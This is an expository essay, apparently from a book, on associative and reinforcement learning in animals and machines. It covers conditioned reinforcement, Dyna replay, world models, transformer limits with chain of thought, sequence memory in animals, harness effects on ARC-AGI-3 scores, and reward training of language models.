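Standard associative models cannot learn an action that brings no immediate reward. In *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) removed this limit by adding conditioned reinforcement. With this mechanism, a signal of reward becomes rewarding itself, as in the device Minsky sketched. For example, a dog that has often heard a click before being fed will work just to hear the click.

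Their learner stores a value v for each behaviour in each situation, and a value w for each situation. When behaviour B takes it from situation S to situation S′, it makes two changes:

- v(S, B) changes by α × (u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B)).
- w(S) changes by α × (u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)).

Here u is the innate value of a situation, such as eating, and α sets the speed of learning. Because w(S′) appears in both lines, value spreads backwards from food to the things that lead to it, one step at a time. The learner is still model-free because it stores nothing about which situation follows which.

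This process can learn long routines. Young chimpanzees in Guinea take years to learn to crack nuts with stones. Five steps with about 40 possible behaviours at each give about 100 million sequences, but a simulated learner mastered the task in about 1,500 attempts. Conditions favoured the learner, because three-quarters of its mistakes left it at the same step instead of sending it back to the start. It also sometimes found an open nut, as young chimpanzees do when they steal from their mothers, so the last step could acquire value first.

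*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) applied the same equations to two experiments that seemed to show planning. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to get food from an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose between the tool and three useless objects, and sent it out of the room. When the ape came back 1 or 14 hours later, it could use whatever it had taken. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported a similar experiment with ravens, in which the useful object was either a stone that worked a feeder or a bottle cap that a person would exchange for food. In some tests the ravens had to pass up a small piece of food to take the useful object.

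Lind simulated 500 animals in each experiment. The animals usually took the right object, simply because it had acquired value during training. As in the real experiments, the ravens did better than the apes. In the simulations, this was because they had more training and had already learned that the other objects were useless. The simulated ravens also passed up the small food. In the model, the chance of choosing a behaviour is proportional to eᵛ. If the useful object has a value close to 6 and the small food has a value of 2, the raven will take the object about 50 times as often. When Lind removed w from the model, the animals never learned to prefer the useful object and increasingly took the small food.

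The simulations matched some results less well. Real ravens did better with the stone than simulated ones. Mulcahy and Call had also run a control in which apes got food for bringing back the tool, without having to use it. If the apes had merely been conditioned, Mulcahy and Call expected them to do as well as before, but the apes brought the tool back only 2 times in 16, less often than in the simulation. Lind replies that the long gap between picking up the tool and getting the food may have obscured the connection. Very few apes took part, so this result is weak evidence for either side.

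Lind claims only that association could explain the behaviour, and the simulations support that. The simulations fit about a dozen averages, using starting values and rewards that he had to assume. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a report on a similar study, concedes that heavily trained apes may pick an item just because it has often brought a reward. But Lind's equations would fail the devaluation test. They change the value of pressing only after a press, so his simulated rat would at first press as much as it did before the reward was devalued.

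The dispute is partly about the word "planning". Osvath and Kabadayi had defined it, in part, as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope". Lind's learner satisfies that definition, although it cannot imagine outcomes or compare them.

In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) designed a test in which choosing a tool for its general value would not help. The team, which included researchers who had disagreed about earlier studies, taught crows to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each with its own apparatus. In the test, a crow saw meat in one apparatus. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it could choose one of the three tools, a ball or a bit of apple, and ten minutes after that it could return to the apparatus. The crows had practised this sequence only with the stick, so a crow that chose the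 object most often rewarded in that setting would take the stick and get nothing.

Of the four crows tested, one chose the right tool in 9 of 10 trials, two in 7 and one in 3, where guessing would average 2. Five other crows had failed to complete the training. Children under five performed at chance on a similar test, even though they remembered which problem they had seen.

These results rule out a learner that gives each tool one fixed value, but Boeckle and colleagues accept that they cannot fully exclude association. The memory of an apparatus could still trigger the choice of the tool that goes with it, though the learner would need to remember the apparatus for five minutes. *Can associative learning be the general process for intelligent behavior in non-human animals?* (Lind and Vinken, 2021) simulated a range of animal intelligence tests, and an associative learner could solve one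 of them only with an added short-term memory.

Pigeons without a useful memory can learn to choose an option that never leads to food. In an experiment by Patricia Cronin, which Enquist and colleagues also simulated, pecking a red light led to a yellow light, then a blue one, then food. Pecking a green light led to blue, then yellow, then nothing. Because blue came just before food, it became rewarding, and the pigeons pecked green about 90 per cent of the time to see it. A model of the whole sequence would have prevented this.

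The evidence on other species is just as contested. The review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* describes scrub-jays that stored food where they had learned to expect no breakfast. Canada jays did not do this, and some similar findings have failed to replicate. Lind says food-storing is beyond his model for now. The devaluation experiments remain the better evidence that some animals use a world model, although pressing a lever looks much less clever than choosing a tool for the next day.

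### Ten steps along a corridor

In 1990 Sutton proposed a method called Dyna, which gives a learner the benefit of a model without changing its learning rule. A corridor shows how it works. The squares are numbered 0 to 10, the learner starts at 0, and there is food at 10. On each move it can go left or right, and going left from 0 leaves it at 0. It stores a value for each of the 20 possible moves, all of them zero at first. After each move it replaces the stored value with

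r + 0.9 × (the highest value stored for the next square),

where r is 1 if the move reached the food and 0 otherwise. It always makes the move with the higher value and chooses at random when they are equal.

On the first run, the learner wanders until it happens to reach the food, which takes 110 moves on average. It learns only that going right from square 9 is worth 1. On the second run, it wanders again until it steps from 8 to 9, and the value of that step becomes 0.9. From 9 it goes straight to the food. The learned values extend back one square per run, so the learner needs ten runs before it has learned which way to go from the start.

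With Dyna, the learner also keeps a model, which is a record of what each move led to, for example that going right from 8 leads to 9. Between real moves, it picks recorded moves and applies the same formula to them as if it had just made them. After the first success, it needs nine such replays if it works backwards from the food, or about 180 if it picks at random from all 20 moves.

| Run | Average moves without replay | Average moves with replay |
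|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 91 | 10 |
| 3 | 74 | 10 |
| 5 | 46 | 10 |
| 8 | 19 | 10 |
| 11 | 10 | 10 |

Without replay, the learner makes about 485 real moves before it knows the whole route, compared with 110 with replay. Both learners use the same update rule, and both end up going right from every square. In this case the model only reduces the number of real moves needed. It doesn't shorten the first run, because the learner has no reward information to pass back to earlier squares until it finds the food.

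Tolman's rats might have been doing something like Dyna. With 14 junctions and one run a day, a one-step learner would need two weeks to carry the value of the food back to the first junction. A rat that had already learned the maze's layout could update the earlier junctions between one day's run and the next. In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that when rats stopped at the end of a track, brain cells that had fired in sequence on the way there fired again in reverse order. That is the efficient order for replay, although the recordings alone don't show that the rats learned from it.

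A model can also hold a learner back when the world changes. In an experiment in Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, a Dyna learner that had found the long way round a barrier never discovered a shortcut that opened later. Its model contained no shortcut, so replay kept strengthening the old route. A bonus for moves it had not tried in a while solved the problem.

### Search in board games

A program can also use a model when it chooses a move, by examining possible moves and replies. Game programs provided the best measurements of how much this adds. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, had a network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a tree search that used the rules of Go to look ahead. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 with the network alone. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program.

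But AlphaGo Zero also searched before each move during training, and the network learned to predict the moves that the search selected. As the network improved, so did the search. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, describes the closely related AlphaZero as a learner that imitates a planner and in turn keeps improving it. The network's own rating therefore doesn't measure what learning could do without a model.

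In 2021 Andy Jones measured how far training can replace search, using AlphaZero-like programs that played the board game Hex. With ten times as much computation in training, a program could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the computation per move, until almost no search remained. Since training happens only once, Jones's figures imply that the tenfold increase reduces total computation if the program would otherwise use more than about ten times its original training computation on search over its lifetime.

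By 2024 a network could play very strong chess without any explicit search. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 15 billion move evaluations from Stockfish, a chess program that searches. The transformer reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. It had in effect stored the results of a great deal of Stockfish's planning.

Such networks may also look ahead. In the same year, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network of another program, Leela Chess Zero. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could identify the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. Training seems to have produced a limited form of planning, although nobody had programmed the network itself to look ahead and its architecture had no separate part for planning.

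All these results come from games with fixed rules and one unchanging goal. Stored values work best in such games because the network can learn in advance what a search would find. But no network of practical size could store perfect play for every chess position, and search can compute an answer for a position that the network evaluates poorly.

### When the goal changes

Geffner distinguishes learners from solvers. A learner derives a way of responding from data or experience, which is slow, but it can then respond quickly. A solver needs no training, but it has to work out each answer from a description of the problem.

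Two programs, DQN and IW(1), played Atari games about equally well. DQN, DeepMind's Atari learner, needed a great deal of practice and then reacted almost instantly. IW(1), a planner, needed no practice, but one version took half a second per move. It tried out actions in a copy of the game and kept a resulting state only if a byte of the console's memory held a value that byte had not held before. An Atari console has 128 bytes of memory, each with 256 possible values, so IW(1) could keep at most 32,768 states, however many sequences of actions were possible.

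The comparison favours the planner, because IW(1) had a perfect model of each game and DQN had to learn from the screen. Geffner acknowledges that solvers need models and that good ones are difficult to learn. His main point still holds, because a solver can handle a problem unlike any it has been given before. Many planners guide their search by first solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never undo anything. For example, a block that moves from one place to another counts as being in both. The planner can then plan for each part of the goal separately, and the length of the easy plan gives a rough estimate of the distance to the goal in the original problem. This method works for any problem that someone can describe in the right form.

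Geffner thought that learners could handle new problems only after experience with related ones, and that fixed-size inputs limited networks. The second limit has mattered less since language models began to accept texts of very different lengths and to work through new problems in writing.

Suppose the corridor also has water at square 0, and the learner, trained only to find food, is now thirsty. Its stored values will send it to the wrong end. If it can practise, it will soon learn the values for water too, and the model will again only have reduced the experience needed. But if it has ten moves to find water or die, a model-free learner starting in the middle will fail, while one that has recorded where the moves lead can work out the route before it takes a step. When there is no chance to retrain, the model lets a learner solve a problem it otherwise could not.

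Planning also helps when there are many possible goals. In a building with ten rooms, there are 1,023 possible errands if each combination of one or more rooms to visit counts as one. A learner with a map and a way of planning can handle all of them after learning the building once, rather than learning a separate set of values for each errand.

A world model helps only with what the learner has had some chance to find out. A planner facing AIXI's choice between two doors would also have to guess. The ibex would need to have seen something fall, or to have inherited the expectation that things fall.

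An engineer could avoid an explicit planner by training one network on many goals, with the goal as part of its input. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that if such an agent is reliable enough at a wide enough range of goals that take several steps, its choices alone are enough to recover an accurate model of its environment. The more reliable the agent and the longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate the recovered model must be. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the full state of a fairly simple kind of environment. Within those limits, a general agent must have a world model, but its designers need not build one in, since a simple learning rule might produce it.

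### Learned world models

Engineers now train world models on recordings, with the same gradient descent they use for other networks. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained a program called Dreamer 4 on recorded play of the video game *Minecraft*. The program learned to predict what the screen would show after each action, then practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions. This is Dyna's idea on a much larger scale. Ordinary trial and error was impossible because the program had no access to the real game during training. Dreamer 4 was the first program to obtain diamonds without practising in the real game. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the program succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

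V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's colleagues at Meta released the same year, comes closer to the case of the changed goal. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Given a picture of the desired result, it predicted the outcomes of possible movements and chose the movement whose outcome should be closest to the picture. It could pick up and move objects in two laboratories where it had received no training, without ever being rewarded for that task. For the longer tasks, people supplied pictures of intermediate stages. Minsky had argued that such intermediate goals reduce a search more than anything else does, so people were still doing an important part of the planning.

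Small errors limit how far ahead a learned model is useful. If each predicted step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, ten steps will all be right about 60 per cent of the time, and fifty steps about 8 per cent. A planner can reduce the problem by looking only a few steps ahead and planning again after each real move, but it may then miss a better route that starts badly.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee an accurate model of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi journeys in New York, and it learned to give valid directions nearly all the time. In 2024 they reported that closing 1 per cent of the streets reduced its accuracy to 67 per cent. The map they reconstructed from its directions contained streets that do not exist. In 2025 they reported a similar result for a network that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. When they adapted it to calculate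 forces, it did not use Newton's law of gravity, and the law that best described its answers made no physical sense.

The taxi network resembles the first commuter, who knows which turns have worked but not how the streets connect. Its training rewarded accurate prediction on ordinary journeys, where knowing how the streets connect makes little difference. Richens's theorem doesn't apply to the network because it was unreliable once the journeys changed. Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2 show that a simple rule can produce a world model, but low error on familiar data doesn't establish that it has.

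## Memory and intermediate steps

A learner that plans has to keep track of its place in the plan, and with too little memory it can't do this however well it is trained. Matching brackets is the simplest example. Suppose a machine reads a string of brackets from left to right and must accept it only if every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. The machine has five internal states, and each bracket moves it from one state to another according to a fixed table.

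When a machine with five states reads five opening brackets, it is in some state before the first bracket and after each of the five. That makes six occasions, so it must be in the same state on at least two of them, for example after two brackets and after five. It then responds identically to whatever follows. If two closing brackets follow, it gives the same answer for two openings and two closings, which match, as for five openings and two closings, which don't. Training can change the table, but every table with five states has a flaw of this kind.

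Adding states only raises the depth at which the machine fails. If the string mixes round and square brackets, the machine must also track the kind and order of the open brackets. There are 2ᵈ possibilities at depth d, so handling every depth up to 20 takes about 2.1 million states. With a stack, a few rules handle any depth, as long as the stack has room. The machine puts each opening bracket on top of the stack. When a closing bracket arrives, the machine removes the top bracket and checks that the two are the same kind. The string is balanced if every closing bracket has a match and the stack ends up empty.

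Every real computer has a finite memory, so strictly speaking it has a fixed number of states too. The advantage of a stack is that the rules stay the same as it grows. A machine that has learned to match brackets nested five deep needs only more storage to match them fifty deep, whereas a machine without a stack needs new states and has to learn what to do in each.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

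A transformer can check whether round brackets are balanced without using a stack. It processes all positions in the string in parallel, so at each one it can compute the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. The brackets are balanced if this number never falls below zero and ends at zero. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer text only gives each layer more to do in parallel.

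This matters when each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, a list of instructions might rearrange five coloured cups in a row, with each instruction using one of the 120 possible rearrangements. A fast way to find where the red cup ends up is to combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one is left. A thousand instructions take 10 rounds and a million take 20. Nobody knows how to do it in a fixed number of rounds for lists of every length without an impossibly large number of components.

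*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what mathematicians have proved about such limits, mostly by comparing transformers with circuits. A transformer that answers as soon as it has read its input can compute only functions in the class TC⁰. The circuits that define this class are built from "and", "or" and "not" gates and from majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input's length, but the number of layers must stay fixed.

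The result assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Twenty bits, for example, are enough to number a million positions. With a fixed number of bits, the network can't spread its attention evenly over a very long text, which puts it in a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates and can't determine whether most of a long string of digits are 1s. Exact real numbers would make a transformer much more powerful, but no computer can store them.

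### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought is the text a language model produces between the question and its answer. Each piece becomes part of the input when the network runs again to produce the next. In the cups example, the model can write down the new arrangement after every instruction. Each run then only has to apply one instruction to the last arrangement, which is the same small amount of work however long the list is.

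In 2023 Guhao Feng and colleagues showed that a chain of thought lets transformers solve an arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps. The table combines their results with later ones that Kolaitis and Sengupta list. In the table, n is the length of the input.

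| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can compute, including the five cups, but nothing that takes an ordinary computer much more than n² steps |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |
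| No limit | Anything that any program can compute |

The proofs have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer has no tape, so at each step it writes down only the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get that position, looks back for the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote. The text serves as the memory and grows with every step.

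The gain comes from running the network more times in succession, which doesn't require writing words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses networks that repeatedly pass their internal activity through the same layers without writing anything. Such a network can do whatever a transformer can do with a deterministic chain of thought, using as many repetitions as the chain has steps. When that number is small, it can do more, because each repetition updates every position at once, while each written step adds a single piece of text.

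For networks with logarithmic precision, the claim that the steps are needed depends on a conjecture. Most experts believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has ruled out that the two are equal. If they were, some transformer could solve all those problems without writing anything down. For networks with a fixed number of bits of precision, the gain from the steps is proven. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that about n steps are enough for the five-cups problem, provided the lists of numbers inside the network can lengthen slightly with the input. The problem is known to lie outside AC⁰, so without the steps the same kind of network must fail on long enough inputs.

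Merrill and Sabharwal also had to idealise the network. Their transformer can divide its attention equally among the best matches and ignore everything else, which an ordinary transformer can only approximate. They slightly altered how it rescales its internal numbers, too. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

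All of these results are about a single network that must be right at every length, so a large transformer might still be able to track the cups through a hundred instructions in one pass. But if the conjecture holds, every such network fails beyond some length, as the bracket machine does. The results also imply that the network can handle longer inputs with the same parameters if it is allowed to write intermediate steps.

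The steps can take a lot of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs about n² steps to determine whether one can drive from one place to another along one-way streets, where n is the number of symbols in the street list. For a list of 10,000 symbols, that is 100 million runs of the network. They consider step counts that grow as larger powers of n probably hopeless in practice.

### Expressing and learning

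Merrill and Sabharwal point out that proving some setting of the parameters works does not show that gradient descent will find it. The limits they prove on what transformers can compute also limit what transformers can learn, but their positive results do not show whether a transformer will learn to use its intermediate steps well.

The task is much easier to learn when the training text includes intermediate steps. If each training example lists twenty instructions for the cups and gives only the final arrangement, there are 120²⁰, or about 4 × 10⁴¹, possible lists. The learner sees a tiny sample of them, with no indication of which step caused a wrong answer. If the examples also give the arrangement after every instruction, the learner only has to learn what each of 120 instructions does to each of 120 arrangements. That is 14,400 facts, or fewer if it learns the pattern they follow.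 Each step also has its own right answer, which removes most of the credit assignment problem.

Written steps therefore let the network compute more and, when the training data include them, make those computations easier to learn. Much human writing does include them, in worked examples, proofs and recipes. Where it doesn't, developers can reward a model for right answers and let it find useful steps by trial and error. Either way, gradient descent changes the parameters as before. The only added mechanism feeds the output back in as input, which takes a few lines of code.

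### Memory for order in animals

A rat learns in 10 to 50 trials to respond to one signal and not another. It can need thousands to learn to respond to a high tone followed by a low one, but not to the reverse. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, collected 108 experiments of this kind on 14 species of birds and mammals. They found no large differences among the species, but a very large difference between people and all of these species. In one task, pigeons had to peck after one colour followed by another, but not after the other three combinations. The pigeons were 85 per cent correct after 1,000 trials with each sequence, while people passed 95 per cent within 25.

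The animals had no trouble with the signals or the apparatus. In another experiment, pigeons learned in about 300 trials to distinguish the sequence BAB from AAA. But they hardly improved in 2,000 trials when they had to distinguish BAB from AAB, which differ only in the first signal.

Ghirlanda and colleagues suggest that animals remember a sequence as fading traces. The trace m of a signal rises towards 1 at the rate r₁(1 − m) while the signal is present, and falls towards 0 at the rate r₂m afterwards. At the end of the sequence, the animal has one number for each signal and no record of their order. Suppose each light lasts long enough for its trace to cover 80 per cent of the remaining distance to 1, and a trace halves while another light is on. The table shows the traces left by four sequences, and the distance of each sequence from red–green on a graph with one trace on each axis.

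| Sequence | Trace of red | Trace of green | Distance from red–green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–green | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Green–green | 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Green–red | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Red–red | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |

Animals confuse red–green most often with green–green and least often with red–red, as expected if nearby points are hard to tell apart. Across 68 data sets, the model's predictions were off by 5.9 percentage points on average. When two sequences leave almost the same traces, a better learning rule doesn't help much, because the information that distinguishes them was lost before learning began. The bracket machine fails for the same reason when two different strings leave it in the same state. But the traces are seldom identical, so the model more often predicts that learning will be very slow than that it will be impossible.

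The proposal covers only arbitrary sequences. Songbirds learn long songs and bats process rapid series of echoes, but Ghirlanda and colleagues attribute these skills to adaptations that serve one task. The proposal also allows for animals performing long routines. The simulated chimpanzees that learned to crack nuts never stored the whole routine, since each step led to a situation that prompted the next. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (2025) draws the same distinction between the sequences an animal perceives and those it performs, and describes a drawback of remembering sequences exactly. Ten signals can form 100,000 sequences of five, and an animal that remembered each one exactly might have to learn the meaning of each separately. Fading traces lump most of these sequences together, which leaves the animal less to learn when order seldom matters.

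None of the 108 experiments used great apes, but Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) tested four bonobos in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*. A screen showed one colour for a second and then, after a short pause, the same colour or another. The bonobo had to press the left button after one particular sequence, such as blue then yellow, and the right button after any other. None of the bonobos had learned the difference in order after more than 2,000 trials, whereas five students solved the task almost immediately.

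The students' test was rather lenient. It ended when a student got 80 per cent of the last 20 trials right, and half the trials used the special order. A student who ignored the first colour and chose the button for the special order whenever the second colour fitted that order would be right in 15 of 18 trials, or 83 per cent. The earlier comparison with pigeons is better evidence that people remember the order. Lind and colleagues also tried to test directly whether bonobos store fading traces, but the apes responded in much the same way to all the test sequences, so the result was uninformative.

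Reindl and colleagues (2025) raised the main objection in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*. They found that both people and chimpanzees distinguish sequences more easily when the order makes causal or logical sense. If so, part of the human advantage in the usual tests may come from how people interpret a meaningless series of colours, and apes may remember order better than those tests suggest. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* that the same data favour their view. Their hypothesis allows for some success by chimpanzees, because they had never claimed that animals can't distinguish two orders at all. That makes it harder to refute, unless its defenders specify in advance how well an animal with fading memory traces could do.

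The experiments also can't show that the human ability is innate, because the students had spent most of their lives reading, counting and following instructions, all of which depend on order. A large and general difference between people and other animals seems well supported, but it is still unclear whether people evolved a new kind of memory or improved an older kind through cultural training.

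### The same model with two kinds of memory

Engineers can change a language model's memory without changing its parameters, which allows a cleaner comparison than one between species. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the controls and the goal by experiment. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, runs the test. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a program's score on each level is the number of actions a good human player needed divided by the number the program needed, squared and capped at 100 per cent. A program that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1 per cent.

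A harness is the software that passes each picture of the game to the model and returns the model's move. It also determines what information the model still has when it makes its next move. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for Astra, OpenAI's newest model, with two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward whatever notes it chose to write. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. The other harness used OpenAI's own way of managing context. It also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the record when it grew too long.

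| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The published headline compared the best scores in each column, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, which came from different levels of effort. Comparing scores at the same level is fairer, and the gap is still more than 35 points in every row. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so small differences within a column mean little. With the standard harness, more reasoning mostly raised the score, as one would expect if the model had to work out again what it had understood a few moves earlier. When its reasoning was preserved, the effort setting hardly affected the score. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens when its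 reasoning was preserved.

OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness then discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own measurements with Astra show an effect in the same direction.

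Since the parameters were identical, the gap can't come from anything Astra learned in training. The model could already infer the rules of an unfamiliar game, but losing its conclusions between moves held it back. Astra could keep notes with both harnesses, though, so neither harness left it entirely without memory. Some of the gap may also arise because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning preserved, which makes the standard harness unfamiliar to them. And the score penalises extra actions so heavily that it can't distinguish a game the model would never solve from one it would solve slowly. The result is therefore strong evidence that memory makes a fixed model far more effective, but weaker evidence that it lets the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

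It also matters that the added machinery was general. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts settings that are open to all users and were not designed for the test, but not harnesses that contain knowledge of it. An experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows why. With a hand-built harness, the model scored 97.1 per cent in a game the harness's builders knew and zero in one they didn't.

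Comparisons between models also shouldn't mix the two columns. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. Astra's comparable score, with the same harness, is 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games are small and predictable and each has a definite goal.

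### Is memory plus a policy enough?

A robot sees a light on its left or right, drives down a corridor and must turn at the end towards the side where the light was. Suppose it has only a policy, which is a function from what it currently observes to what it does. The view at the junction is the same in both cases, so the robot will turn correctly half the time, whatever the policy's parameters. It can solve the problem with one bit of memory that records which side the light was on.

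*A Minimal Architecture for General Cognition* (Gashler, Kindle and Smith, 2015) argues that memory and a policy are all that general intelligence requires in theory. The paper's agent stores its beliefs as a list of numbers, b, and has two learned functions, m and π. After each observation x, it updates its beliefs to m(b, x) and then takes the action π(b). If b is long enough to represent any state of the agent's world, and m and π can be any functions, the agent can update its beliefs and act on them as well as any other agent. A further component, such as a planner or a model of the world, therefore could not give it a new ability.

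Gashler and colleagues nevertheless propose a more complicated design, because they think the simple agent is very hard to train. It needs a teacher who can name the right action for every possible belief, and it could never outperform its teacher. They therefore add a model that predicts how an action will change the agent's beliefs, a model that links beliefs to camera images, a model of how desirable a situation is, and a planner that uses all three. The predictive parts can learn from everything the agent observes, with or without a teacher. In one demonstration, the training program reduced each picture of a simulated crane from 9,216 numbers to two, which roughly matched the crane's position and cable length. The resulting model could predict the crane's movements several hundred steps ahead.

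The point about teachers is too strong, because reinforcement learning can train a policy without anyone knowing the right actions. AlphaZero, for example, became better at chess than any human who could have taught it. But it also used a built-in search, which fits the broader claim that extra components make training practical.

The argument for sufficiency is valid, but it depends largely on allowing "any functions at all". These include perfect play at chess, which no practical network could store. The results on transformers show more precisely that a network with a fixed number of layers can't compute every function as its inputs grow. The agent can overcome this limit if it can update its memory many times before it acts, as a language model does when it writes out its steps. A small fixed network can then do what would otherwise take an enormous one. The agent therefore needs time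 to think as well as memory and a policy. With enough time and memory, it is in effect an ordinary computer running a learned program.

Gashler and colleagues show only that a suitable pair of functions exists, which is little evidence that a given learning rule would find them from the agent's experience. For example, the network that learned to copy even numbers never found the setting that also copies odd ones.

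## Reward training and guided search in language models

After pretraining, a language model can sometimes solve a hard mathematics problem, but it may need hundreds of attempts. Engineers now usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model then succeeds on the first attempt much more often. Some researchers think this training only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while others think it creates abilities the original model lacked.

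### Learning from checked answers

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With GRPO, a training step works like this:

- The model writes several solutions to one problem, say eight. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so the solutions differ.
- A program checks each solution. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests. A correct solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0.
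- The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.
- Gradient descent makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

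This is close to what "Reward is enough" proposed, except that the learner has already been through pretraining.

If all eight solutions fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most often on problems just beyond the model's ability, where it most needs to learn. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight 99.2 per cent of the time, so it will learn from only about one group in 125. If it never succeeds, it is on one of Minsky's mesas, where small changes make no difference to the score.

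### Many samples from one model

To find out what a model could already do before this training, researchers sample many answers to each problem and count the problem as solved if any answer is correct. The share of problems solved with k samples is called pass@k. If each answer has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1 in 1,000, that chance is 1 per cent for 10 samples, 10 per cent for 100, 63 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 3,000.

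Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning, solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and the other in 1 per cent. The trained model solves the easier one in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the harder one.

| Samples per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
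| 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 8 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar pattern when they compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with few samples, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of samples and usually overtook them. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 samples.

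They also tracked a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on olympiad-style problems. The table shows its results on those problems and on similar new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
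| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

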